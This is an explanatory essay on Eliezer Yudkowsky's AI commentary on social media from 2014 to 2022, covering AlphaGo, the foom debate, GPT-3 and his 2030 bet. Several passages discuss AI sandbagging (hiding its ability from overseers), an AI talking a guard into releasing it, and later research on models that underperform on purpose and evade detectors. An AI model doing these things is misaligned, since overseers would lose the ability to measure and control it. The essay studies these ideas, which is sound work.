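# Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about AI on Facebook, Tumblr and Twitter, 2014 to 2022

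## Where did Yudkowsky write between 2014 and 2022, and why there?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 11 September 1979) is an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence. The EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* entry describes him as the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. This work is motivated by worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky also often writes about timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI, and foom, a very fast rise of an AI from modest to overwhelming ability, which he debated with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

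Until 2013 Yudkowsky wrote mainly on blogs. He and Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. In early 2009 he used his posts there as the seed of LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, according to the EA Forum's short history of the site. Between 2014 and 2022 he posted much of his commentary on AI on social media instead, including posts on the Go-playing program AlphaGo (2016) and threads on the language model GPT-3 (2020) and the company OpenAI (2021). He also posted fiction and writing advice on Tumblr during these years.

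### Leaving LessWrong

*Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, compiled by riceissa, gives the dates of his posts outside the Sequences, the long series of essays on reasoning that made the site well known. It lists 21 posts from 2013, the last on 16 September, and then none until 2 July 2016. The list doesn't include comments, which he still wrote occasionally.

Accounts differ on why Yudkowsky left LessWrong. According to the site's own history page, many core members drifted away around 2013 as the San Francisco Bay Area community grew and they became busy with other projects. MIRI by then had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to do AI research and leave community-building to others. In the EA Forum history's account, he turned mainly to fan fiction; he was then writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his very long reworking of the Harry Potter books. According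 to *LessWrong*, an article on a wiki hostile to the site, he left because it wasn't fun anymore.

All three could be true, but the first two don't explain why he posted on Facebook, since someone too busy with research or fiction to post on LessWrong ought to be too busy to post essays anywhere.

The usual explanation for why Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook is that he had more control over discussions there. One LessWrong user, not quite sure of the memory, recalled him saying that on LessWrong he got drawn into endless point-scoring with dedicated forum arguers, whereas on Facebook he could block anyone too tiresome to engage with. This account is secondhand, but it fits his conduct. Another user observed that he occasionally banned people from the LessWrong Facebook group, and from his own page, for very low-quality posts. Users thought that banning someone on LessWrong would have brought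 him heavy criticism, and that some of it would have been directed at MIRI because of its ties to the site.

In July 2010 a contributor called Roko speculated that a future benevolent AI might punish people who had understood the importance of funding its creation but hadn't given all they could. Yudkowsky deleted the post with all its comments and then tried to suppress discussion of it, which kept people talking about it for years. Moderation was still contentious in the winter before he left. The posts riceissa lists for those months include a new rule against discussing hypothetical violence against identifiable people (23 December 2012), a statement of deletion policy three days later, and a link to an official "uncensored" thread on Reddit in February 2013.

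Facebook had advantages besides the block button. Many LessWrong writers had moved to the Bay Area and already used it to keep up with one another. Readers found it easier to type a short comment there than to register on somebody's blog and publish one. One user complained that substantive discussion of rationalist blog posts tended to happen under the Facebook links to them. Yudkowsky could also have written on his own site, his Tumblr or two group blogs, so he probably chose Facebook deliberately.

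LessWrong users still objected that old Facebook discussions were hard, perhaps impossible, to find again. His posts there also excluded some prominent people in the community who refused to use the service on principle. One critic argued that he could have reached the same audience by hosting his essays on a WordPress blog and sharing the links on Facebook, which would also have given him an archive that people could search and cite. That seems right about the essays, but the comments would then have been split between two places, and they were what he apparently wanted to control.

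### The attempt to win him back

Activity on LessWrong peaked in 2011–13 and was lowest in 2016–17. From 2017 a new team rebuilt the site and let authors moderate the comments on their own posts. Authors could choose a moderation style, including one called "Reign of Terror". They could also ban users and delete comments, even without leaving a visible trace.

Users quickly guessed that the team had Yudkowsky in mind. Under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, one commenter advised the others not to bother arguing the merits, saying the decision had already been made and was meant to attract him by "catering to his whims". The team did agree to build a public moderation log, so that readers could notice if somebody was deleting a lot. In the comments on *Meta-tations on moderation towards public archipelago*, another post on the same policy, users suggested gentler tools,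 such as an off-topic section for weak comments or a "highlights" section for strong ones.

The argument about tools rested on an argument about how much LessWrong had lost by his absence. One persistent critic of the policy granted that losing the author of the 2007–2011 essays was a major loss, but held that time had caused it and no moderation system could undo it. To this critic, what mattered was what the site would gain if he came back now. If he would write there only under Facebook's conditions, the site would get his Facebook posts and the discussions that came with them, which the critic thought poor enough to lower the site's average quality. A supporter of the policy replied that an essay has to exist before anyone can criticise it, and that a site its best authors avoid will make little progress however good its standards of debate.

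The critic also predicted that writers who escape challenge get worse, and claimed that anyone could see this had already happened by comparing Yudkowsky's current writing with his writing from ten years before. Another user agreed that the median Facebook post was less impressive than the median Sequences essay, but thought this was because Yudkowsky had used up his best ideas first and nobody keeps matching their greatest work. A decline would fit both explanations, so comparing his earlier and later writing can't settle which is right. That would require a comparison with a writer of similar age and output who had continued to be challenged, and nobody in the discussion named one.

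The attempt to draw Yudkowsky back worked somewhat, for a while. According to riceissa's list, he published seven posts in October and November 2017 and ten in 2018. The 2017 posts include two of his better-known pieces on AI, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* and *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. The 2018 posts include *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, *Meta-Honesty* and *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*. But several of the 2018 essays were copies of things he had already put on Facebook. The copies were easier to find and link, which met the practical complaint, but Facebook remained a place where he published first. Around the start of 2020, a LessWrong user said that the changes made at Yudkowsky's request had failed to lure him back, which was only slightly too harsh.

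### Tumblr

LessWrong's writers spread to personal blogs, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr, a movement that people on and around the site came to call the "LessWrong diaspora". Tumblr is a blogging service where users repost each other's entries and add their replies. Scott Alexander, who wrote for LessWrong before starting the blog Slate Star Codex, drew a fantasy map of the community in *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*. There were too many people on Tumblr and Twitter to show them all, so he chose more or less at random among those he knew.

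Little of Yudkowsky's Tumblr writing is quoted, and most of what is quoted is fiction or advice about fiction. The piece with the most about AI is "My April Fools Day Confession", from April 2014. In it he claims to be an ordinary man from a parallel Earth called dath ilan who woke up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, and he says his celebrated ideas are what every child there learns at school. LessWrong's *dath ilan* page describes that world as no more technologically advanced than ours, and possibly a bit less, but much better at coordination.

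Secular Solstice's *Dath Ilan*, a speech written for the community's winter solstice gatherings, gives an example of this. Electric cars with long-range batteries are expensive, so it would make sense to run short-range ones as a self-driving fleet and summon a long-range car only when someone needs it. Self-driving is hard on open streets but much easier in closed tunnels, which would fill with fumes unless the cars were electric. Each step depends on another, so Earth stays stuck. In dath ilan, everyone learns about such traps (Nash equilibria, in game theory, where nobody gains by moving alone) at age nine. Once computers and batteries were good enough, people there built the whole system together, starting with a test city.

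The confession applies the same idea to AI. The relevant passage survives in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a compilation on the EA Forum. The narrator recalls that nobody at home ever discussed nanotechnology, engineered viruses or advanced machine intelligence, and concludes that the people in charge must have decided public discussion would only make things worse. Chip development had stalled about ten years before he left, which he now thinks was deliberate. The schools gave surprising publicity to the theory of self-modifying agents, and he now thinks this was meant to get many people to look at the mathematics that dath ilan's AI developers were using. When he found himself on Earth, he decided that his purpose, if he had one, was "handling Earth's intelligence explosion", and he was dismayed at how slowly support arrived.

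It is a joke, but also a fairly complete statement of his position in 2014: a competent civilization would slow its hardware progress and keep quiet while it worked out the theory, and ours was doing neither. He kept using the setting for years. In later fiction quoted in the same compilation, dath ilan's leaders consider having about a fifth of the world's smart people pretend to burn out or retire so that they can work on a secret project under maximum security. In another passage, the civilization's most rigorous thinkers give 97% odds that the people it has frozen at death will eventually live again. According to the compiler, Yudkowsky confirmed he meant that dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds. If so, he thought a civilization could solve the problem but doubted that Earth would, which matters for interpreting the despair in his later posts.

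His other substantial Tumblr work was the "Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters". katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* told LessWrong readers on 30 December 2014 that he had recently finished it as a series of Tumblr posts, and Vaniver (2016), in *Yudkowsky's Guide to Writing Intelligent Characters*, linked to it again almost two years later. The guide sorts clever characters into levels. At the first level, they act like people with inner lives and pursue their own interests where a lazier plot would have them do something stupid. The second level involves puzzles. In a 2020 podcast, which a commenter on *HPMOR the probably untold lore* partly transcribed, Yudkowsky called the climax of his own Harry Potter novel a Level 2 puzzle, in which the hero has to assemble facts from inside the story and find a creative use for them. He considered this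 the book's largest literary flaw. The Alignment Forum describes the fiction he helped to popularise as playing fair, meaning that the reader could have found the answer first.

This shows the move between sites, though none of it is about AI. In June 2013 he had posted similar advice, *How to write deep characters*, on LessWrong, but eighteen months later LessWrong got only a one-line link.

Yudkowsky hardly figures in the best-documented Tumblr argument about his work. In *Tumblr on MIRI*, Scott Alexander (2014) describes how a user called su3su2u1, who had a physics doctorate and worked in machine learning, dismissed MIRI as "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years earlier, replied that it had got Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk to listen to a fringe worry. He also pointed to the standard AI textbook, in which Stuart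 Russell and Peter Norvig spent three pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race and cited a paper by Yudkowsky on the subject.

su3su2u1 called that publicity. If the purpose of outreach was to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, then citations would show whether it had worked, and there were hardly any. By this count MIRI had managed 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its whole existence, about what a single physics student might publish in half the time.

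MIRI's defenders answered that the institute had turned from outreach to mathematical research only in 2013. su3su2u1 didn't accept this, having heard MIRI's speakers describe research as its main purpose well before then. Robby, a MIRI employee, explained more candidly that the staff was small and that Yudkowsky, by far its best researcher on the problem, was "very slow at writing formal, technical stuff". By the end, Alexander thought the two sides agreed that MIRI had done well with the public and badly with journals, but disagreed over whether the poor record with journals was a failure or a matter of timing.

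su3su2u1 had the stronger argument about journals. The complaint also applies to Yudkowsky's choice of outlets, since a researcher who puts his ideas into Facebook posts leaves other researchers little to cite. Yudkowsky appears only once in Alexander's account, in a quoted remark vouching for his colleagues' mathematical talent. One of those he praised was Paul Christiano, a MIRI collaborator whom su3su2u1 then quoted against MIRI. Christiano doubted the scenario known as foom, and thought it very unlikely that AI would leap to superhuman ability through rapid and unanticipated developments.

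### Twitter and the surviving record

By about the start of 2020, Yudkowsky had shifted again and seemed to spend more time on Twitter than on Facebook, according to one user in a LessWrong discussion of whether the site should bend its norms to keep its best authors. The user added that the discussion under his tweets was even lower in quality, or absent.

That remark weakens the case that he left LessWrong because he couldn't manage the comments. If that were his reason, the new LessWrong should have suited him better than Twitter, where anybody can join in. The user drew roughly this conclusion and came to distrust the site team's account of Yudkowsky's reasons. Perhaps control was only part of it. Twitter also has a block button, its posts take less effort to write, and they reach strangers. A blogger who compared Twitter with Facebook in 2017 described Twitter as more of a stage, where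 many people find it hard to speak because too many others are watching, and thought its threading of replies was even worse than Facebook's.

The format changed what he wrote. On Facebook he could set out an argument at essay length and then defend it against the commenters he chose to allow. On Twitter he had to split an argument into a chain of short posts, each of which could be shared without the rest, and many of his posts were single remarks. On 19 December 2020 he dismissed the "postrationalists", a loose set of Twitter writers who had grown out of the rationalist community, by joking that they were "way too post to have a shared thesis". One of their critics disagreed and wrote a long essay explaining what the thesis was.

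Much of the record of these years survives because somebody copied it. su3su2u1's Tumblr no longer exists, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, which gives the novel 1.5 stars out of 5, is readable only because another blogger archived it, noting that this was not an endorsement. Yudkowsky's own posts survive in a similar way, as cross-posts on LessWrong or quotations in other people's essays. People who copy a post keep the striking passage and usually leave out the comments under it, so his claims are easier to find than the replies he got at the time.

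## What did he conclude from AlphaGo in 2016?

In Facebook posts about AlphaGo in January, March and September 2016, Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be nearer than people thought, and that one company could pull far ahead of everyone else on the way there. AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. For decades Go was the standard example of a game that people played well and computers played badly. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, a result DeepMind announced on 27 January 2016. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

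### The January post

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would suggest that little time remained before AGI. On the day of the AlphaGo announcement, he posted that AlphaGo was such a sign. He warned that nonprofessionals take alarm too easily, and said that neither robotic cars nor Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had been one. The post survives in a copy that user-inactivated, a commenter on the discussion site Hubski, pasted under the news.

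Chess programs like Deep Blue look ahead through enormous numbers of moves and score the resulting positions with rules that people wrote. That works badly in Go, which has far more possible moves and where good positions are hard to describe in rules. AlphaGo instead relied on neural networks, which learn from examples. Policy networks picked out promising moves, and value networks estimated who was winning. A search procedure then combined these results with simulated continuations of the game. Even without looking ahead, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. The full program won 99.8% of its games against other Go software.

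Human masters play Go largely by intuition. Yudkowsky thought they could do this because the brain's way of learning carries over well to new tasks. DeepMind had already shown that a single network design could learn many old video games. If such networks could also learn Go, he wrote, perhaps "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and existing algorithms were already touching on its foundations. He was alarmed by what the result implied about how hard the whole problem was, though he didn't claim that deep learning itself would lead to AGI.

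This went well beyond the evidence, since a method that learns one intuitive skill might not learn the others. But it has held up better than anything else in the post, because networks trained by fairly simple methods went on to handle language, mathematics and programming.

He gave no reason for dismissing robotic cars. One LessWrong commenter, who worked in machine learning, found them more interesting than Go programs and asked whether Yudkowsky had any unusual record of successful predictions. His view of Deep Blue had some support from an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), who considered AlphaGo the more significant advance in AI technique, though Deep Blue was still ahead in absolute performance because it had beaten the best human player.

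### The March post

Yudkowsky wrote the next post after AlphaGo won game 2 against Lee and published it while AlphaGo was winning game 3. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, reprinted it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), with notes he added after game 4.

Professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee had been doing well until the balance shifted late in the games. Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board. AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win, so a win by half a point counted as much as a large one. Lee's chances might have been shrinking steadily while the visible territory stayed about even.

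If so, the games illustrated what Yudkowsky called "edge instantiation". The best solution to a problem often lies at an extreme of the possibilities, and it may lack features that people assume any good solution must have. Strong human players usually build a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo's goal did not include territory, and at this level a visible lead turned out to have little to do with winning, so AlphaGo did not build one.

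Another of his ideas was "instrumental efficiency", meaning play so strong that an observer can't predict any particular error in it, even if it isn't perfect. He argued that someone who prefers move X when AlphaGo plays Y should conclude that they have misjudged X or Y, and his comment on the professionals who thought they had spotted mistakes was "Ha ha." Similarly, share prices sometimes make big moves, but an ordinary investor can't predict their direction.

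People used to describe early chess programs in psychological terms, saying that one didn't understand the centre or that another moved its queen too much. As the programs improved, these descriptions stopped helping anyone predict the next move. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of a strong program as a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that leads to a win. Real programs are weaker than that, but anyone who could say in advance how a program's moves would differ from the time machine's would have found a flaw in its play.

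He recommended the same approach for predicting a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To guess whether it would do something, he recommended asking whether any alternative leads to more paperclips, rather than imagining it with a human psychology. Its exact action would still be hard to predict, just as AlphaGo's moves are. A person who always knew where AlphaGo would move could play as well as AlphaGo.

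AlphaGo also considered moves that its opponents never thought of, which Yudkowsky called "cognitive uncontainability". In the stronger form, people can't see why a solution works even after seeing it. His example is an 11th-century inventor who has unlimited power to search through designs for cooling a house, but only 11th-century knowledge to judge them with. The inventor might see the point of evaporating water, by analogy with sweat. But a diagram of an air conditioner would look stupid to the inventor, who doesn't know how pressure relates to heat. Go has fixed rules that people fully understand, so it allows only a little uncontainability. Yudkowsky expected much more in poorly understood domains, such as when an AI tries to talk a human guard into releasing it.

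Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo seemed to play an even game until it won because of the structure of Go, not because it was sandbagging, or performing below its real ability. It had trained against copies of itself and probably had no model of human opponents. He did expect a sufficiently capable AI whose goals differed from its programmers' to hide its strength from them.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Later in the post, Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first settler to overpopulation in five months, the time between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches. He also saw AlphaGo as a clear case of local capability gain, in which one project pulls far ahead of all others. As far as he knew, DeepMind hadn't worked with the companies that sold Go programs and had used few of the details they had worked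 out, mostly starting afresh with one big insight.

### Superhuman with bugs

After Lee won game 4, in which AlphaGo played strangely, Yudkowsky added a note admitting that he was surprised and that AlphaGo's loss at least partly invalidated the post. He wrote that the even-looking boards might be a quirk of the search algorithm after all. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few were actually stupid. He also thought there might be a wider range than he had expected in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit it. He added that his argument still held for chess programs, which had left that range years before.

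A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that the result meant only that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, and that programs of its type play badly once they fall behind. In the commenter's view, calling this bad play a bug protected Yudkowsky's story from the evidence.

Later work supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis but weakens his claims about efficiency. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman successor to AlphaGo. Its "cyclic" attack gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attack could work even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. The team's Go expert learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

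KataGo's developers then trained it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from those games to the training, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. Attackers won more often against the undefended program, so the training probably made attacks harder to find, but human players can handle these positions easily.

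In 2016 Yudkowsky expected "debugged, unambiguously superhuman" Go programs within a few years. The programs became unambiguously superhuman in ordinary play, but they still had bugs. A person who knows about the cyclic attack can predict a particular error by a program that would easily beat them in a normal game, which instrumental efficiency rules out.

### The September post

On 14 September Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in a much shorter post. He found it amazing that neural networks worked at all, and terrifying that researchers could apply enough computing power to make their training methods work. He compared this to watching a trillion spiders with the intelligence of earthworms "using tissue paper to construct nuclear weapons".

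His emphasis had changed since March, when he credited DeepMind's success to a big insight. The spiders succeed through sheer numbers and 100,000 years of work. This matters for his argument about concentration because, if success depends mostly on computing power, whoever can afford the most hardware will lead, and rivals can anticipate this and buy their own.

### One company or many?

In the March post, Yudkowsky reopened his 2008 debate with Hanson, who expected progress to spread across many firms that traded components and expertise. The two argued on Facebook, and Hanson then explained his position in *How Different AGI Software?* on Overcoming Bias.

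Hanson agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a single product greatly. But most of the value in any industry comes from many small improvements, and a nation's economy grows more steadily than a firm because it adds up the work of many teams. Since AGI would have to handle nearly all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, he thought its scope was more like a nation's than a product's. AlphaGo was a very narrow product, so a large jump by one team wasn't obviously unusual. To persuade him, somebody would have to show, with data from many software projects, that some kinds of AI produce innovations that are both unusually large and unusually general. He didn't put the chance of a local foom at zero, but thought the idea got too much attention.

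One reader supplied a small piece of such data. Computers had recently beaten the best human player of Arimaa, another board game, and a paper broke down the winning program's gain of about 400 points over the previous year on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added small amounts.

Hanson's distinction seems right to me in AlphaGo's case, because we can't learn from a Go program how a system as broad as an economy will develop.

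 It also means that steady progress in narrow products says little against Yudkowsky.

During the match, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, suggested that AlphaGo could learn the game without human examples. In an interview quoted in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a LessWrong discussion thread, he guessed that this would take "a few months or so". DeepMind revealed the result, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It had a single network, which learned only by playing against itself and became superhuman after three days. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

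In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side against Hanson, who had doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge. A simpler design had played better without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. Yudkowsky had based his case for foom mostly on AI systems improving themselves, but the Go result suggested that abilities could rise very fast even without self-improvement. He conceded that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go suits learning by self-play because it is a closed system.

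Hanson replied that computer science already had simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that broad systems would still need complicated combinations of many tools, so finding another was little evidence about whether one team could overtake the world. Some LessWrong readers thought he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. That criticism seems fair, because a design that needs less specialised knowledge than its predecessors is at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last, and by the time of the cyclic attack there were several superhuman programs to try it on.

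### How big was the jump?

In January 2016 Yudkowsky repeated DeepMind's estimate that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. The estimate had some basis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that others had expected it sooner. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year off. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, had said in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

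Yudkowsky bet against AlphaGo in its match with Lee Sedol and lost. In 2021 he recalled that "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given the program a 20% chance of winning and that he hadn't disagreed. A LessWrong user checked the public forecasting sites and found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks. Yudkowsky answered that anyone could forecast on these sites, and that he remembered the lower figure coming from superforecasters. He may be right about some of them, but over 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus had given AlphaGo more than a 20% chance.

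Another user defended the larger point, arguing that forecasters had still been surprised, but by the Fan Hui result rather than the Lee Sedol match. That is plausible, but it makes Yudkowsky's bet look worse. He had publicly called AlphaGo a break with the trend in January, and then in March he bet that it would lose. In his 2017 post, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the debate with Hanson. This supports the direction of his views, but he was surprised too and lost money, so it is weak evidence that he forecasts well.

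In September 2021, Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve gradually, challenged Yudkowsky on the size of the jump. Christiano measured strength in "stones", after the extra stones that a weaker Go player receives as a handicap. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, roughly four years earlier. About one stone of that gain came from more computing power, so on these figures AlphaGo was close to the trend. DeepMind's later systems then gained about eight more stones, which put them seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. After allowing about three stones for extra computing power, Christiano estimated that they were five or six years early.

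Yudkowsky distrusted the unit, suspecting that somebody had chosen it afterwards to make the progress look smooth, and asked about Elo. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, but he redid the calculation using Elo ratings. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level. That was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He lowered the estimate to about ten years to account for better hardware and the way self-play exaggerates ratings, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also said he had understated how much of the gain came before the Lee Sedol match.

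So Yudkowsky's figure of a decade was about right for the strongest system of 2017, but probably too high for the one he was writing about in January 2016.

Christiano's main argument still held after the correction. Very little money had gone into Go before DeepMind arrived, so a serious effort could still make a lot of easy progress. He expected fewer such jumps as investment in AI grew. Chess, which had attracted far more work, fits this explanation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of previous progress, and the notable one, in 2008, was worth four years. Yudkowsky had guessed, without much confidence, that chess would show jumps for Deep Blue and for DeepMind's programs.

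The essayist Gwern made the best case for Yudkowsky's side, in a comment that Scott Alexander quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that the older search methods had stagnated and by 2021 still couldn't beat human champions on their own. AlphaGo appears to fit the trend in ratings, but the trend continued only because somebody found a new method. Christiano could accept all of this and still ask what predictions followed from it. He complained that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a success for his view without offering bets on anything similar.

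### The next sign

Yudkowsky made one forecast of that kind in the January post. He wrote that the next sign might be a similarly discontinuous jump in machine programming, in which AI would not reach human level but would do things people had considered impossibly difficult for it.

By 2021 programmers were using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, for routine work, and Yudkowsky thought it could matter a great deal economically. Code-writing systems have since gone far past the level he named, through a long series of models that were each somewhat better than the last. That looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expected than another sudden jump like AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of argument was that steady progress on a benchmark can hide a sudden change in what a system is useful for. That may be true of programming too, but he hadn't said what he would measure or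 how large a jump would count. He deserves credit for picking programming in 2016, but rather less for saying the ability would come as a jump.

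## What did he say about GPT-3 and about timelines?

GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020. It was 116 times larger than its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, by Gwern's count. Given a text, it predicted how the text would continue. If the text contained a character, GPT-3 predicted what that character would say next, so it could produce an expert's lines or a fool's depending on how the text began.

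In July 2020 Yudkowsky posted a Twitter thread, which survives in a copy on LessWrong, about one such character. Arthur Breitman had been using AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses, but John kept getting it wrong. In a balanced string every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, so "(())" is balanced and "(()" isn't.

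Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 might have been unable to recognise the pattern, or might have recognised it and predicted that John wouldn't. He thought the second case could be the first example of an AI pretending to be stupider than it was. He found it scariest that nobody could tell which had happened.

He offered $1,000 if OpenAI had any way to tell "definitively" whether GPT-3 had deliberately sandbagged in that run. Only OpenAI could collect, and it couldn't win merely by showing that GPT-3 failed to learn parentheses as complicated as Breitman's even after many attempts with other prompts. Yudkowsky agreed that this would answer the question, but in a less interesting way. He expected OpenAI not to claim the bounty, and there is no sign that it did. He also urged the company to save the inputs and random seeds of every run, so that people could reproduce the run exactly, and to find better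 ways to see what goes on inside future systems.

### Could GPT-3 balance parentheses?

One LessWrong user responded to the thread by testing AI Dungeon. If GPT-3 was only playing a slow student, it should have done better in roles that called for the right answer. Characters introduced as mathematicians still did badly. A calculator in the story, meant to check for balanced parentheses, accepted one balanced formula and rejected another. Real Python rejects code with unbalanced parentheses, so the user also got the game to imitate a Python prompt, but its output didn't correctly distinguish programs that should run from those that shouldn't. When the user asked for examples of balanced strings, the game eventually got stuck producing opening brackets.

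The user concluded that GPT-3 was doing something close to autocomplete and that Yudkowsky's demand for proof was outrageously one-sided. The user wrote that Yudkowsky would tear apart a demand for definitive proof that God hadn't burned the Virgin Mary's image into a piece of toast.

These trials are decent evidence against the role-playing explanation, but people who used GPT-3 outside the game got better results. One user found a prompt that gave correct answers for four short strings on the first attempt. Another found that GPT-3 did badly with bare parentheses but could fix them in code such as f(f(f(x))). Gwern had reminded users on 17 July that samples of GPT-3's output can prove that it has a piece of knowledge but not that it lacks it, because most of the failures he saw went away once he found a better prompt. GPT-3 probably had a weak and unreliable ability with parentheses, and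 neither of Yudkowsky's explanations quite describes that.

Several commenters found the question odd because GPT-3 had been trained to imitate text, so a text about somebody slow should lead it to produce a slow person's mistakes. One compared this to asking for a cartoon and getting one from a system that could also have made a photorealistic picture. Another argued that GPT-3 would really be pretending only if it predicted a less likely continuation to serve some other goal. Breitman said that GPT-3 hadn't "pretended" not to know things, and attributed much of the behaviour to AI Dungeon's role-playing set-up.

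Yudkowsky's defenders thought a real example would still be useful, because they could point to an observation instead of a theory when somebody doubted that an AI would ever have an ability and not use it. They also said the thread showed a lack of tools for telling the two explanations apart. One of the sceptics more or less conceded this, giving 99% odds that nobody could tell which was right by looking at the numbers inside GPT-3.

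Commenters suggested ways to test GPT-3 from outside. It assigned a probability to every possible continuation, so a tester could compare the probability it gave the correct answer after an introduction to a clever person and after an introduction to a dull one. A large gap would suggest that it had the knowledge and adjusted its answers to fit the character. Another suggestion was to prompt it to get true-or-false questions wrong much more often than chance, which is hard without working out the right answers. Either test could have shown what GPT-3 was capable of, but not what had happened in Breitman's run, which was the question the bounty was offered for.

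By 2025 and 2026, experiments had shown that language models can sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when something in their instructions or situation gives them a reason to, and that some do it without being told to. Detection is still unreliable. Reading a model's written reasoning catches some cases, and further training on a task often brings out a hidden ability, but models that researchers trained to sandbag have evaded several kinds of detector. This supports Yudkowsky's general worry and his request for better tools. It doesn't make John a good example, because the later experiments mostly concern models that underperform to get some result, and GPT-3 had no apparent reason to hide anything.

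### The bet on 2030

The GPT-3 thread gave no date for AGI. Yudkowsky had called AlphaGo a sign of short timelines in January 2016, and a year later he made a bet that people often quote as his forecast. He made it with Caplan, an economist with a perfect public betting record, who published the terms on the blog EconLog (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AGI under their control, but not if they build one and turn it loose.

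*Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's later blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the bet as 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". The odds are 50-50 only if the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is zero. Let p be the probability that AI ends the world by the bet's deadline and r the yearly real interest rate. Over 13 years, the bet favours Yudkowsky if 100(1 + r)^13 is greater than 200(1 − p). He breaks even at a p of 50% with no interest, about 35% with interest at 2%, about 17% at 4%, and about zero at 5.5%. Caplan therefore saw it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

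Yudkowsky explained in the same comments that the idea was partly a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on AlphaGo and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his, so he wanted Caplan to bet that the world would survive. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view. But he added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for, and that people might draw conclusions from that. The bet suggests he thought the danger could come soon, but it doesn't show how likely he thought that was.

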